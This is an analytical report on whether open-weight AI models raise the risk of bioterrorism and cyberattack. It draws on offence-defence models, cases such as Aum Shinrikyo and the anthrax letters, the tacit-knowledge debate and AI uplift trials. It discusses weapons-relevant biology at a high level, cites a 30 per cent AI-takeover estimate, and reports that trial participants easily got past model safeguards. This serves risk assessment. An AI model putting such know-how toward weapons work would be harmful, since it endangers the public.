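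This pattern gives some support to advocates of open models, who argue that defenders should have the best tools too. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that defenders do better when both sides tend to find the same flaws, as they might if both used the same AI model. However, the simple version assumes that a flaw is harmless once the defender finds it, but someone still has to write a fix and millions of users have to install it. It also assumes that programmers add no new flaws. Because they do, defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than programmers create them.

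Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together guarantee the pattern. First, full protection at any point must stop an attack there. Second, the defender must eventually be able to protect every point. Third, at lower levels of spending, the attacker must be able to find a gap. Fourth, an attack must do real damage if it gets through at any point and fail if it is stopped at every point.

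Missile defence probably fails the requirement to protect every point. If each interceptor stops its target 80 per cent of the time, then on average two missiles get through when ten face ten interceptors, and 20 get through when 100 face 100. A ship can't surround itself with a wall of interceptors because they would get in one another's way, so the attacker keeps gaining as both sides add weapons.

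The same condition looks hard to meet for pathogens, which Garfinkel and Dafoe leave to later work. Sotos notes that influenza A has about 880 million variants that differ by two genetic letters. Only a tiny fraction would behave differently, but developing a separate vaccine for each dangerous one would still be hopeless. Amodei mentions protective equipment and air disinfection with far-ultraviolet light, which would work against many pathogens at once and so could come closer to full protection. He still expects attackers to keep the advantage for now.

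### Access widens even without a release

The number of people able to use a dangerous capability also grows as AI becomes cheaper to train. An image classifier that cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 cost $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). The paper distinguishes an access effect, in which more people can afford a given level of performance, from a performance effect, in which the same budget buys better performance. Companies with the largest budgets therefore tend to discover dangerous capabilities first and can stay ahead as those capabilities spread.

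Publishing a model's weights lets everyone else skip the cost of training. In this framework, much of the harm from a release comes from giving people early access to capabilities they would have gained later anyway. Suppose a release gives a million people a capability three years early, and the chance of a successful attack is 1 per cent in each of those years. The release then adds about 3 percentage points of risk. It adds more if better defences would have been ready by the end of the three years, because without the release attackers would have faced those defences from the start.

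Staying ahead is useful only if the leaders can use better AI for protection. Pilz and colleagues think this could work in cybersecurity, where a stronger model can find flaws before weaker ones do. They are less hopeful about biology, because even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model. Followers could also catch up if AI performance reached a technical limit.

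*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models*, a critique from February 2026, objects that Amodei's essay never mentions open models, although most of his proposed defences depend on a company controlling its model. It includes a reply to an earlier version of the objection from Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo expected that by the time an open model became dangerous, perhaps in 2028, far stronger closed systems would probably discover any terrorist group using it to build a bioweapon. The critique responds that this would require something like worldwide surveillance, and that help with bioweapons is arriving before the systems meant to stop it. The timing seems the more serious problem, because having far stronger closed systems in 2028 would not protect anyone from an attack in 2027.

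### An estimate in expected deaths

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a 2025 forum post, estimates that open models able to significantly help amateurs make bioweapons would raise the chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which killed about 30 million people, by "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. The comparison is with a world where only well-guarded hosted models have that ability. An increase of exactly 0.1 percentage points would mean 0.001 × 30 million, or 30,000, extra expected deaths a year.

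The post's headline figure is higher, perhaps 100,000 deaths a year. With 30 million deaths per pandemic, that would require an increase of about 0.33 per cent a year. The difference might come from the word "somewhat" or from the small chance of a much deadlier pandemic, which the author says makes up a substantial part of the risk. The 0.1 per cent is a judgement about how many slightly competent bioterrorists exist, and commenters disputed it from both sides. One thought it too low, while another noted that the security expert Bruce Schneier once ran a contest for cheap ways for terrorists to do great damage, and that terrorists have not used the many ideas it produced.

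Despite the deaths, the author thinks that releasing such models would probably do more good than harm. They expect release to lower the risk of AI systems escaping human control, because researchers outside the companies could study and modify the models and the public would become more aware of what AI can do. The author puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent and expects perhaps 20 per cent of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people, to die from takeover and other AI-related causes. On those figures, a year of open release would offset 100,000 deaths if it reduced the larger toll by one part in 16,000.

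The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the takeover estimate and on whether open models reduce that risk. The author acknowledges that they might instead increase it by speeding up AI development. One commenter saw little sign that safety researchers used DeepSeek's largest open models and thought that most worked with small ones, which will become dangerous later than large ones. If so, developers could provide most of the research benefit without publishing their most capable models.

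Without the takeover benefit, the author reaches the opposite verdict. Valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset that, open release would have to raise GDP by about 0.1 to 1 per cent compared with offering the same model only as a hosted service, and the author doubts that it would. Even with the takeover benefit, the author declines to campaign for release, calling it "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain, but also opposes campaigning against it. The author recommends removing virology data from training, which might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, and much better screening of DNA orders.

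### Whether small attacks would come first

All these calculations assume that governments don't respond as the danger grows. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), argues that they would. Before AI makes bioterrorism a thousand times more effective, he writes, it will make such attacks twice as effective, so an anthrax mailing might kill two people instead of one. He expects the government to panic at that point and ban everything. Most bioterrorists are also very incompetent, and the non-state attacks that Wikipedia lists have a median death toll of zero. He concludes that people worried about AI should save their political influence for dangers that would give no warning, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system.

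Alexander concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no attempted attack between the twofold and thousandfold stages. If this interval lasted two years and attempts happened once every five years on average, the chance of no attempt, and so no warning, would be about 67 per cent. But he thinks AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. If it raised the rate to one a year, the chance of no warning would fall to about 14 per cent. He also expects AI-assisted hacking to alarm the public by itself.

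His reply is more convincing on hacking, because attacks on computers are common enough to provide a steady signal. The anthrax example assumes that harm grows smoothly, but with a contagious agent, unlike anthrax, an attacker might go from killing nobody to starting an epidemic with only a small improvement in skill. Investigators would also need to learn that AI had helped, and an attacker who ran a downloaded model at home would leave no records with its developer.

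The response might also come too late or not reach far enough. Alexander says China produces the best open-weight models, so an American ban would not stop new ones. A worldwide ban would prevent stronger releases but leave earlier downloads in use, so the warning has to come before anyone publishes a model that could enable the large attack.

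## What small groups have done with destructive technology

The calculations so far have used hypothetical numbers for how many people try to cause mass death and how often they succeed. History is the best check on both, but there are few cases. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, counts only two known attempts by anyone outside a government to make and spread an airborne biological weapon. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the first attempt in the early 1990s, and in 2001 someone mailed anthrax to journalists and politicians in the United States. In one cruder attack, in 1984, followers of the Rajneesh religious movement contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella, which made about 750 people ill but killed nobody.

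### Aum Shinrikyo

Few terrorist groups have had as many resources as Aum. It grew from a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s to about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, and controlled about two dozen properties there. It was willing to spend millions of dollars on its weapons. The head of its biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and then virology at doctoral level, and another senior member was a medical doctor. The cult had long predicted an apocalypse, and seems to have decided to start one after spending millions on the 1990 parliamentary elections and winning hardly any votes.

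Most of what outsiders know about the biological programme comes from the cult's former leaders. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews and correspondence with them for a project led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the project, uses the study's findings. In 1990 the cult sprayed large volumes of what it hoped was a deadly toxin near two American naval bases, Narita airport and the Japanese parliament, among other places. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, not even the members who accidentally exposed themselves, and the authorities didn't notice. Anthrax attacks in 1993 apparently harmed no people either. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a harmful strain of either anthrax or the organism that produces the toxin, and that it would probably have failed at later steps anyway.

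Aum did better with chemistry than with biology. In 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people according to Wittes (2011), in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*, or 14 according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. Wittes gives a total of 6,252 injuries, while Transformer counts 50 severe ones. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports Danzig's view that the chemical programme went better because a trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel".

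The cult's organization also held it back. Its leaders did most of the important work themselves, which kept the programme secret but cut it off from people with the right skills. Policing was very lax. In 1993 officers collected samples after neighbours complained of a foul smell, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack, and no Japanese law specifically banned making poison gas. Even so, ordinary police work delayed Aum considerably. When police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in 1990, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities.

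According to the summary of the study that Wittes reprints, Aum's failures should not be too reassuring, because a group that keeps trying may eventually succeed. That is true of Aum's chemical programme, but in its biological programme the cult returned to its original toxin in 1993 and failed again, so the case gives little evidence that persistence alone would have been enough.

### The anthrax letters and the number of people who try

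The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people. The FBI attributed them to Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors had charged him. A National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, one employee with professional training and a working laboratory did what a wealthy cult could not. He may have been able to kill more people, since some of the letters told the reader to take penicillin, which suggests he wasn't trying to kill as many as possible.

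Very few people with relevant training seem to do anything like this. Transformer notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet no biological attack there since 2001 has been as deadly as that year's anthrax letters. At 10,000 a year for 25 years, those graduates have accumulated about 3 million person-years since finishing. When something has not happened in *n* trials, a standard rule of thumb puts the 95 per cent upper limit on its probability at about 3 ÷ *n*. If each person-year counts as a trial, the upper limit for an attack that deadly is roughly one in a million per graduate per year.

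The earlier table used the same figure, but as an assumed rate of attempts, whereas here it is an upper limit on the rate of attacks deadlier than the letters. The true rate could be far lower. Including older scientists and other countries would lower the limit, but most biology PhDs have never handled a dangerous pathogen, and excluding them would raise it. The record is therefore consistent with either a negligible or a worrying risk from skilled people.

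It probably also undercounts attempts. Japanese authorities missed Aum's 1990 attacks because nobody fell ill, and a less conspicuous group could have failed in the same way without anyone finding out. Interest is also more common than action. Anders Breivik, who carried out the 2011 attacks in Norway, advocated anthrax in his manifesto, but Bleek found no evidence that he had obtained any.

### The argument over tacit knowledge

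Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who study weapons programmes, argue that the main barrier to biological weapons is tacit knowledge rather than materials or information. Their best evidence comes from governments that had plenty of both. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes how Soviet scientists designed an anthrax weapon in Russia and sent samples and extensive written procedures to a factory in Kazakhstan. The factory took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team from the Russian institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site took three more years.

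In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that American weapons scientists thought it had taken them about two decades to know their agents well enough. Skill with one organism also transfers poorly to another, so a group that fails with one and switches, as Aum did, largely starts again. When she asked former weapons scientists whether terrorists could do the work, they tended to say at first that it would be easy, but they changed their minds after going through the stages one by one.

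*Barriers to Bioweapons* argues that some of the knowledge needed to make these weapons belongs to teams and organizations, and that no single person can hold all of it. It also argues that secrecy makes this knowledge harder to build up, because people in a covert programme can't share what they know freely. If one person made the anthrax used in the 2001 letters, that is evidence against the claim that the work requires a team, although Bruce Ivins, the FBI's suspect, had learned his trade inside an institution. The Soviet factories were also trying to meet military requirements, and a terrorist group might settle for much less.

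The opposing view is that biotechnology is de-skilling, meaning that its techniques gradually require less tacit knowledge. *Could Terrorists Exploit Synthetic Biology?* (Tucker, 2011) sets out both sides. Undergraduates and even advanced high-school students can now use some methods that once needed specialists. The political scientist Gautam Mukunda and two colleagues went further and described synthetic biology, which tries to make living things easier to engineer, as a deliberate effort to reduce the need for tacit knowledge.

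Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, reply that making a process more systematic doesn't make it easy for everyone. Manufacturers build aeroplanes from standard parts, but a member of the public still can't build one and fly it. They also cite a study of a student team in iGEM, an international competition to engineer living cells. One member had hoped to combine computer modelling with laboratory work but gave up the laboratory work after a few weeks because there was no time to learn even the basics. Past predictions of de-skilling have not always come true. Tucker mentions research by the historian Helen Anne Curry on unfulfilled claims, made between 1925 and 1955, that amateur gardeners would soon be creating new plants with radiation and chemicals.

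### Two synthetic viruses

Both sides cite as evidence viruses that scientists have built from published genetic sequences. A team at Stony Brook University in New York made poliovirus this way in 2002. People who feared de-skilling saw a method that terrorists might copy. Vogel studied the team's work and found that the written protocol was not enough. According to Tucker, one step depended on subtle tricks and sensory cues, without which nobody could reproduce the experiment.

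In 2007 the security scholar Gerald Epstein and three co-authors predicted that within ten years it might be easier to synthesize almost any dangerous virus than to get it another way. They didn't claim that amateurs would be among the first to do so. News broke in 2017 that the virologist David Evans and a colleague had made horsepox, which is harmless to humans but closely related to smallpox. They had ordered long stretches of its DNA by mail. The World Health Organization wrote that their method had not required exceptional knowledge or skill. But Evans told the magazine Undark that it takes a tremendous amount of skill, according to Popular Science's *It's easier than ever to make DNA from scratch*.

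Specialists who assessed the work also disagreed. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall (2017), in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, concluded that such experiments would remain technically challenging even after publication, which limits who could misuse them. *The De Novo Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* (2017) says the experiment crossed a Rubicon and brought the return of smallpox one step closer.

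Much of this disagreement is about whom to compare the scientists with. Many trained virologists may be able to use a method that a beginner could not. The horsepox work is decent evidence that the number of capable experts is growing, but it provides little evidence about novices, because no novice took part. If skilled people are as reluctant to attack as the record so far suggests, each additional capable expert adds less risk than each newly capable member of the general public.

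### What each side expects from AI

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley expects AI to help experts more than beginners, because beginners can't tell when a model's advice is wrong, and even perfect instructions don't give them hands-on skill or the judgement to adapt a procedure to a particular laboratory. She also objects to assessments that look only at designing a biological agent, since well-funded programmes have failed at production and later stages. In *AI and bio threat assessments*, Vogel accepts that AI could become a concern for bioweapons but calls that possibility distant.

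Others think the barriers are already breaking down. Hiebert's *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?* quotes Jason Matheny, the president of the research organization RAND, and his co-authors as saying the barriers "are falling apart". Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer that he expects AI agents to run specialized biology software for users and explain the results in ordinary language. That would remove an obstacle even for some scientists. Transformer's reporter, who has a PhD in neuroscience, struggled to make sense of the output of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

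Jefferson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of tacit knowledge. The first is knowledge that experts could write down but never have, and an AI model trained on enough discussion among scientists might well supply it. The second is physical skill, which a person has to practise. The third comes from specialists in different fields working together. A model that knows something about every field might provide some of what missing specialists would have said, though Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would answer that such knowledge only forms when people share the work.

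If she is right, beginners with AI should do only slightly better at hands-on tasks than beginners without it. If the de-skilling side is right, they should start to catch up with trained people. Trials that put beginners in a real laboratory can test these predictions for particular tasks, though not for a whole weapons programme. The historical record can't, because no group in it had a tool that could answer questions at every step.

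### Dynamite and the Kalashnikov

Some weapons have spread to small groups very easily. In *Power to the People*, Cronin (2020) argues that technologies such as robotics, 3D printing and AI are giving ordinary people lethal power that only states used to have, and that states' recent efforts to prevent this are failing. According to a review in Small Wars Journal, she separates closed technological revolutions, in which somebody restricts access to a new technology, from open ones. Nuclear weapons are an obvious example of the closed kind. Her main historical examples of the open kind are dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle.

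Dynamite was made for mining and construction, and its commercial value drove production around the world. Anarchists used it for bombings, and each successful attack encouraged imitators. War on the Rocks reports Cronin's finding that the vast majority of 1,291 recorded bombings took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. That fits the idea that supply drove the attacks but doesn't prove it, because factories and political violence both tend to cluster in industrial regions.

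The Soviet Union designed the Kalashnikov for its own army, then supplied it to allies and let them manufacture it. Like dynamite, it was cheap, portable and usable with very little training, and people other than the attackers had reason to mass-produce it. Even Aum bought Kalashnikovs, along with equipment to produce its own copies.

Governments mostly responded after the weapons were in circulation. Britain made it a crime in 1883 to possess explosives in suspicious circumstances, during a bombing campaign by Irish republicans, and European states met in Rome in 1898 to coordinate their policing of anarchists. Those measures had some chance of working because dynamite gets used up and has to be replaced. Rifles last for decades, so later export controls did little about the tens of millions that already existed. Open model weights are like rifles in this respect because a downloaded copy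 doesn't wear out.

Both of Cronin's weapons spread widely, so they can't show by themselves which of their features helped them spread. Chemical and biological weapons are a useful comparison because the few groups that badly wanted them mostly failed. Nobody sold these groups a finished weapon, so they had to develop the skill themselves. How AI compares therefore depends on what a model gives its user. Working attack software is close to a finished weapon and might spread as dynamite did, but someone who gets advice about biology still has to do the practical work, at least until machines can do that too.

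### Why averages mislead

Most attacks by small groups kill few people or none, but the average death toll of past attacks is a poor guide to future danger when one very rare attack could kill more people than all the others combined. In the earlier hypothetical case, an attack that kills 10 million people succeeds once a century on average. Any given 25-year period has a 78 per cent chance of containing no such attack. An estimate based on a period without one would put the danger close to zero, although the true average is 100,000 deaths a year.

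The death toll from the subway attack is a poor measure of the danger. Transformer reports that the sarin could have killed hundreds of people, potentially thousands, if the cult had released it as originally planned. The cult's intentions would have been the same, but anyone studying the record afterwards would have drawn very different conclusions. In a comment on the Danzig study quoted by CNAS (2011), the newspaper columnist David Ignatius compares the situation to Russian roulette, in which many chambers turn out to be harmless but some are loaded.

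The low number of past attempts is also an unreliable guide to the future because whether people try depends partly on whether they think it will work. Bleek reports that Asahara, after his biological attacks failed, decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into wasting their time. A tool that made success more likely could therefore also persuade more people to try, an effect the simple model leaves out because it treats the number of attempts and the success rate as separate.

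## Controlled trials of whether AI helps novices do harm

Since 2024, researchers have run uplift trials, which offer a way to test the competing predictions about tacit knowledge and de-skilling.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people, usually with little relevant experience, and randomly assign them to two groups. One group gets AI models as well as the internet, and the other gets the internet alone. Random assignment should make the groups similar in skill and motivation on average, so a large difference in results is probably due to the AI. Asking volunteers to make a weapon would be unethical, so the volunteers attempt a proxy task that needs similar skills, such as producing a harmless virus. Judges then score the work without knowing which group it came from. Participants always know whether they have AI, which could affect how hard they try.

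The control group determines what the trial measures. Suppose 5 per cent of beginners succeed with the internet alone, 10 per cent with an open-weight model that anyone can already download, and 12 per cent with a new model. Beginners are 2.4 times as likely to succeed with the new model as with the internet alone (its uplift), but publishing its weights would raise their success rate by only a fifth, from 10 to 12 per cent (its marginal risk). The control groups in the trials below had no AI, so the results measure uplift and not marginal risk.

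A control group without AI is also becoming artificial. Search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, and researchers have to block these.

### The first trials

In a "red-team" study that RAND published in 2024, 36 participants played the attacker, working in small teams to plan a biological attack on paper. Some teams had one of two AI models, and others had only the internet. Compared with the internet-only plans, those made with one model scored slightly lower and those made with the other slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The participants used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help.

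OpenAI's study from the same year tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and used a research version of GPT-4 that refused less often. AI raised the experts' accuracy scores by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, although the pattern fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's expectation that AI helps experts more than beginners.

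These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models have improved. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models. Both studies also tested only written work, so they could not show whether AI helps anyone in a laboratory.

In a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to engineer bacteria in the lab to produce insulin, some with OpenAI's o1 model and some with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and with ten people only a very large effect could have reached significance.

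### The largest laboratory trial

The best evidence on hands-on work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of practice in the main techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The 77 people in the AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use only the internet, where they could read discussion forums but not post questions.

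Participants in both groups attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff gave each person a goal but no instructions, and the list of available materials included irrelevant ones. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered completion of all three as their main measure of success. Two couriers mixed the samples from both groups before passing them to the scorers, who saw only code names.

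Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
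| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Four people in the AI group completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group, which had no AI. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about 76 per cent of the time. The result surprised most specialists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster had expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to succeed.

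### How a null result can accompany a positive estimate

A comparison based on nine successes is very imprecise. If one more person with AI had succeeded and one fewer without it, the AI group would have done better. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

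Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates than they saw, about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, they estimate that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence.

The researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model, which accounted for differences in task difficulty and people's skill. This gave them 765 outcomes to analyse (153 people times five tasks) instead of 153. They estimated that AI multiplies a beginner's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is about 86 per cent.

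The two results are compatible because the main comparison was too imprecise to detect a modest benefit. The combined estimate suggests that there probably was one, but it is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Its interval includes the possibility of no effect, and the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded. The interval's upper limit may be more useful, because it makes a fivefold improvement at a typical task look very unlikely with the models and users of mid-2025.

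The clearest sign that AI helped was in growing cells. People with AI succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. Their higher success rate narrowly missed statistical significance among all 153 participants but reached it among the 128 who attended nearly every session. Since the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons, one borderline result could easily be due to chance.

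Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the control group on 21 of them. These comparisons are far from independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually completed the earlier ones, so the result is weaker evidence than 21 out of 22 would otherwise be. But it does suggest that AI helped people get started.

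Success was concentrated in a few people. If each person's results on the three core tasks had been independent, about 1 per cent of the internet group and 2 per cent of the AI group would have completed all three, given the rates in the table. The actual rates were much higher, partly because nobody could start producing a virus without first growing cells. Similar shares of the two groups completed all three tasks, but only nine people did so in total, which is too few to support a firm conclusion.

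The trial gives some support to both sides of the argument over tacit knowledge. Beginners with AI did only slightly better than those without it, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would expect. But more than half of those without AI learned to grow human cells using websites and videos, a skill that specialists had thought people mostly learn from a mentor.

### Larger gains at a desk

Trials of written and computer-based work now show much bigger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners difficult computer-based biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for some of them. On a test of practical virology, beginners with AI scored 28 per cent, against 5 per cent for those with only the internet and 22 per cent for experts without AI. The beginners with AI outscored the internet-only group on seven of the eight sets of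 tasks, and outscored the experts on three of the four sets with expert scores.

Their headline figure, that AI made beginners 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, and they rise faster than the chance itself. Accuracy rose by a factor of roughly three and a half, from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, which is still a large gain. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, repeats the 4.16 as though it were a ratio of accuracies.

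The design is weaker than that of the laboratory trial. The ten participants without a science or engineering background alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed pattern. Only the other 47 were randomly assigned to work with or without AI, and they typically did one task each.

In the one set of tasks where AI didn't help, both groups started with the published paper that described the method they needed. People with AI scored 53 per cent and those without it scored 58. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI helps mainly by finding the right source, so giving both groups the paper removed most of its advantage. If so, uplift depends heavily on how well the control group can search, and a determined attacker with months to spare might search much better than a volunteer. But this explanation is uncertain, because some models refused to help with these tasks and the researchers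 accidentally left out part of the instructions.

AI developers also run uplift trials and publish the results in "system cards", which describe a model's tests and safeguards. Zhang and colleagues write that Anthropic's 2025 trials found AI notably helped beginners plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and that this finding contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. In a later trial, biologists with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high on a virus-reconstruction problem with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone.

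The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, reports a trial in which 33 trained biologists planned a catastrophic biological scenario. They earned 64 per cent of the available marks with AI and 37 per cent without it. The judges considered none of the plans fully workable. This is one of the few uplift results for a 2026 model, but the participants' skills would already get them past some of the obstacles that stop a beginner.

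Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion about beginners. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts using AI were almost five times more likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus than those using only the internet. The same article describes internal AISI studies in which novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI. Without a control group's success rate, those results don't show how much the AI contributed.

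### Why the results differ

On a written test, a beginner can hand in the model's answer. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, models working alone often did better than beginners using them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49 per cent, while beginners with AI scored 25 per cent. A beginner's score on such a test therefore depends largely on whether the model can answer the questions and whether the beginner trusts it. In a laboratory, however, someone still has to do the work by hand, and poor technique can kill the cells.

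Beginners also seem to struggle to recognize bad advice, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley warned. In the laboratory trial, models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and chemicals. Participants with AI asked for materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

Some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the group with AI rated it less useful at the end than in the second week. Four in ten of that group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, though more skilled users might have got more help.

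An incomplete written plan can still be good, but building a virus requires every essential step to work. A model that improves nine steps out of ten might raise a plan's score considerably and still leave the person unable to build the virus. A large gain in a study of written plans therefore may not mean an equally large increase in destructive capability. For the same reason, progress could look slow and then speed up if later models fix the remaining steps.

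### Trials of hacking

RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* found little sign that AI greatly improves people's ability to hack, though one might expect it to because much of hacking is desk work. The researchers gave AI to half of the participants at each of several skill levels and asked everyone to carry out three complete attacks. The differences between participants with and without AI were generally not statistically significant at any level, and there was only limited evidence that novices gained more than others.

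Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks with or without AI, so the trial couldn't detect a modest benefit on them. The newest models in the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out in August 2025. Trials like this also measure a person working with an AI assistant, while newer systems can carry out many of the steps on a computer themselves. For attacks carried out on a computer, tests of the model alone may be a better guide than uplift trials.

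### What the trials leave uncertain

The most serious weakness is the age of the models tested. Luca Righetti, one of the laboratory trial's authors, wrote for METR that four new leading models came out while it was running. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published, and in September 2026 *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still relied on the 2025 trial. The review also cites work showing that current models can accurately guide a user through rebuilding live poliovirus from purchased DNA. That work is a warning about what the models know, but it doesn't measure how much better a beginner would do with them.

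The proxy tasks could make a real attack look easier or harder than it is. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA work and let people attempt the tasks separately. A real attacker would have none of this help and would also have to choose, produce and release something dangerous. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks, study at home and ask other people for help, none of which the trial allowed. Righetti thinks trials may underestimate AI's real contribution because participants take time to learn how to use it and other companies later build better tools around it. Trials also estimate the effect on a typical volunteer, while the danger comes from a few unusually determined people.

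Beginners may be the wrong group to watch. AI might make people with some training dangerous first, because they can ask better questions and spot more errors. But they are rarer than beginners, and the historical record suggests that very few of them attack. No published trial seems to have tested whether AI helps trained biologists with hands-on work of this kind. Righetti expects this to be substantially harder to study.

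Companies with an interest in the results paid for or supplied much of this research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, helped fund the laboratory trial, along with Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorized publication, though no funder had authority over the design. Kathleen Vogel, who has long argued that tacit knowledge is the main barrier, also sat on the board. The main measure was registered in advance and the scorers did not know which group each participant was in, which made the outcome hard to bias. Outsiders have less protection against bias when a developer tests its own model. Los Alamos paid for its pilot from its own research budget, but OpenAI provided the models.

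Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6 per cent of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. The abstract's wording, "reported little difficulty", is stronger, since some participants may have had trouble and not mentioned it. The result still suggests that hosting a model gave little protection in mid-2025 if its refusals were the only barrier.

Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies use before each launch. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, which he considers affordable, but it also took a team of four more than a year. For a hosted model, the delay may be tolerable because the provider can tighten its safeguards if a trial later finds substantial uplift. Righetti acknowledges that this reasoning does not apply to irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's weights.

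## How quickly dangerous capability reaches downloadable models

Laboratory trials are too slow to keep up with new models, so most evidence about a new model's dangerous capabilities comes from tests of the model alone. Evaluators can run these capability tests before a release and give the same test to open-weight and closed models, so the results are also the main evidence on the open-weight lag.

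### What a capability test measures

The Virology Capabilities Test, a written exam from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, covers practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment gave an unexpected result. The questions are so hard that a model can outscore most expert virologists and still get more than half of them wrong. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the test does not measure whether a model could help someone through a whole attack.

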